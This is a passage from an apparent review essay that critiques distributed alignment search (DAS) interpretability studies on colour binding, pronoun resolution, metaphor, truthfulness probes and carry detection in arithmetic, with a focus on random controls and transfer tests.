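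The study's random control is also hard to interpret. Patching one random direction produced the intended colour 58% of the time, which Steele and colleagues attribute to colour information leaking through any direction. But a random direction in a large space normally transfers very little, so the model may already have preferred that colour in many of these cases. Comparing the 58% with the rate for unpatched runs would show how much the patch contributes. The learned subspace did much better than this baseline, but the calculation for random directions shows that we should expect a search to do so anyway.

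### Could the same search have supported another hypothesis?

A search that can connect any difference in the input to any output will support whichever hypothesis we give it. Steele and colleagues address this concern, citing the theorem by Sutter and colleagues. They restrict the search to linear subspaces and argue that two of their results would be unexpected if DAS had merely fitted the training data: a subspace trained on one kind of context also gives control in other kinds, and there is a separation between what the model reports and what it infers.

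In the second experiment, the text included a rule, for example that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour succeeded every time but never changed the recipient. Another subspace, trained to change the recipient, also succeeded every time but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses different subspaces to report the colour and to reason with it.

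This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each search was trained to change a different output. If DAS can find two directions that connect the same difference in activations to two outputs, we would expect a similar separation whether or not the model keeps the two uses separate. Training a third subspace to change an unrelated word would be a useful control. If that also worked without affecting the colour or the recipient, we could infer little from the separation about how the model reasons.

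Trinley and colleagues built three datasets to distinguish their rules. In each dataset, two of the rules predict the same pronoun for the source sentence. They trained DAS separately for every rule on every dataset, and in Qwen2.5-7B all nine searches scored between 0.82 and 1.00. The model may contain all three mechanisms, as Trinley and colleagues conclude, but the search may also be flexible enough to produce whichever pronoun it is trained to produce. It can't always do this, since group binding in the smallest OLMo model scored only 0.25 on one dataset.

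In their next, more revealing test, Trinley and colleagues froze each learned subspace and tried it on all three datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the recency subspace scored 0.90 on one dataset, while the group-binding and stereotype subspaces scored 0.32 and 0.39. On another, recency scored 0.53 and the other two scored 0.94 and 0.81. Recency therefore seems to have its own subspace. They acknowledge that group binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace, but they still describe three separable subspaces in their conclusion.

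The conditions for independence in *Parasite Features* are difficult to apply here, because all three rules concern the same pronouns and two also depend on the occupation. A model may still process related features separately, so we can't rule out a mixed direction just because the features are related.

Another experiment in the pronoun study shows that a high DAS score doesn't measure how much a model relies on a rule. Trinley and colleagues combined the three rules in a simple model that predicts how often each pronoun appears. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the predicted and real frequencies was 0.915, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out group binding didn't change this figure, even though that rule's DAS scores were 0.92–0.96. Leaving out stereotype lowered it to 0.859. The combined model might have obscured a small contribution from group binding, but the DAS scores gave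 no reason to expect that this rule would matter least.

Trinley and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry the pronoun, without using the learned subspaces. In the smallest OLMo model, disabling 11 selected heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads reduced it by 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for pronouns in that model, but in Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the selected heads had no more effect than disabling random ones. Measuring whether the important heads write along the DAS subspaces or read from them would help connect the two sets of results, which could currently describe different mechanisms.

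### Do the subspaces work beyond their training data?

Steele and colleagues ran the most extensive transfer tests. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to others. In Qwen2.5-3B it switched 100% of the answers in the kind of context it was trained on and 81–85% in the others, while a random subspace of the same size switched 28–38%. They scored transfer on an index where 0 matches the random subspace and 1 matches the original context, and decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as success. The average index was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future, a context they introduced only later.

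These results make it unlikely that the subspace is overfitted to one kind of sentence. They don't show whether it carries a tag or a colour, because swapping green for blue should work equally well for a painting and a belief.

Li and colleagues found that a metaphor subspace trained on eight topics at once, such as temperature and taste, worked better on each topic than one trained on that topic alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared subspace scored between 0.50 and 0.97 across the topics, and the separate ones between 0.31 and 0.65. The shared subspace was trained on more data, so they repeated the comparison in Gemma 2 9B with equal amounts of data. The shared subspace still did at least as well on six of the eight topics. This supports a shared representation, although all the sentences had the same simple form and the models always chose between the same two labels.

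They therefore also tested free text by asking the models to explain an adjective. After the patch, Llama-3.1-8B explained the "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and unfriendly". The learned subspace changed literal explanations into metaphorical ones in 12–47% of cases and did the reverse in 9–19%, so its effect isn't limited to the labels.

Li and colleagues got these results with a strength of 5, which moves the activation by five times its distance from the target average within the subspace. This could easily push the activation outside its natural range, so the experiment is better evidence that the subspace can steer explanations than that the model normally uses it to write them. The average difference was usually more effective at the same strength.

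A direction found on one set of questions may represent something narrower than correctness, even if the model uses it on those questions. Cho and colleagues tested DAS on the datasets they trained it on and list transfer between datasets as untested. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, did little better than chance on three other datasets, with an average AUC of 0.39–0.66 depending on the model. On a fourth dataset they scored below chance, and the best direction there was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to 0.73–0.91 in the instruction-tuned models.

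### When the search fails: carrying a one

DAS doesn't always find a subspace that seems to work. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and again after all post-training.

The experiment used pairs of four-digit sums in which a carry enters a column in only one of the two. For example, 1234 + 2153 = 3387 and 1239 + 2158 = 3397 both end in 7, but only the second carries a one into the tens column. Patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change only the tens digit, turning 3387 into 3397. A patch counted as successful only if the model wrote the whole expected answer.

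Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 to choose among layers, positions and training runs, and kept 64 for the final test. The selected patches swapped about half of the 4,096 dimensions in layer 7, just before the model calculated the relevant column. They succeeded on 1 of the 64 test pairs (1.6%) in the earlier version of the model and 8 (12.5%) in the final one. Success rates were also low on the pairs used for selection, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the problem wasn't just a failure to generalise.

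Dalton's other interventions gave similar results. A probe predicted the carry from the last token of the prompt about 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions perpendicular to it. The random control is informative here because the probe's direction was chosen for its connection to the carry. Copying whole activations for eight tokens at layer 27 never produced the expected answer on the 64 test pairs.

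DAS probably avoided a false success partly because the test was strict, requiring the patch to change one digit of the answer by exactly one and preserve the rest. The search was also limited to rotations. In Llama-3.1, too, rotations had mostly failed to find a carry, while a slightly more flexible map scored well.

Dalton doesn't conclude that Olmo adds without a carry. The model might spread the carry over several tokens or represent it non-linearly, or the search might have looked in the wrong places. The experiment does show that a search that can use thousands of dimensions can fail, at least when it has to produce a precise answer on new problems.
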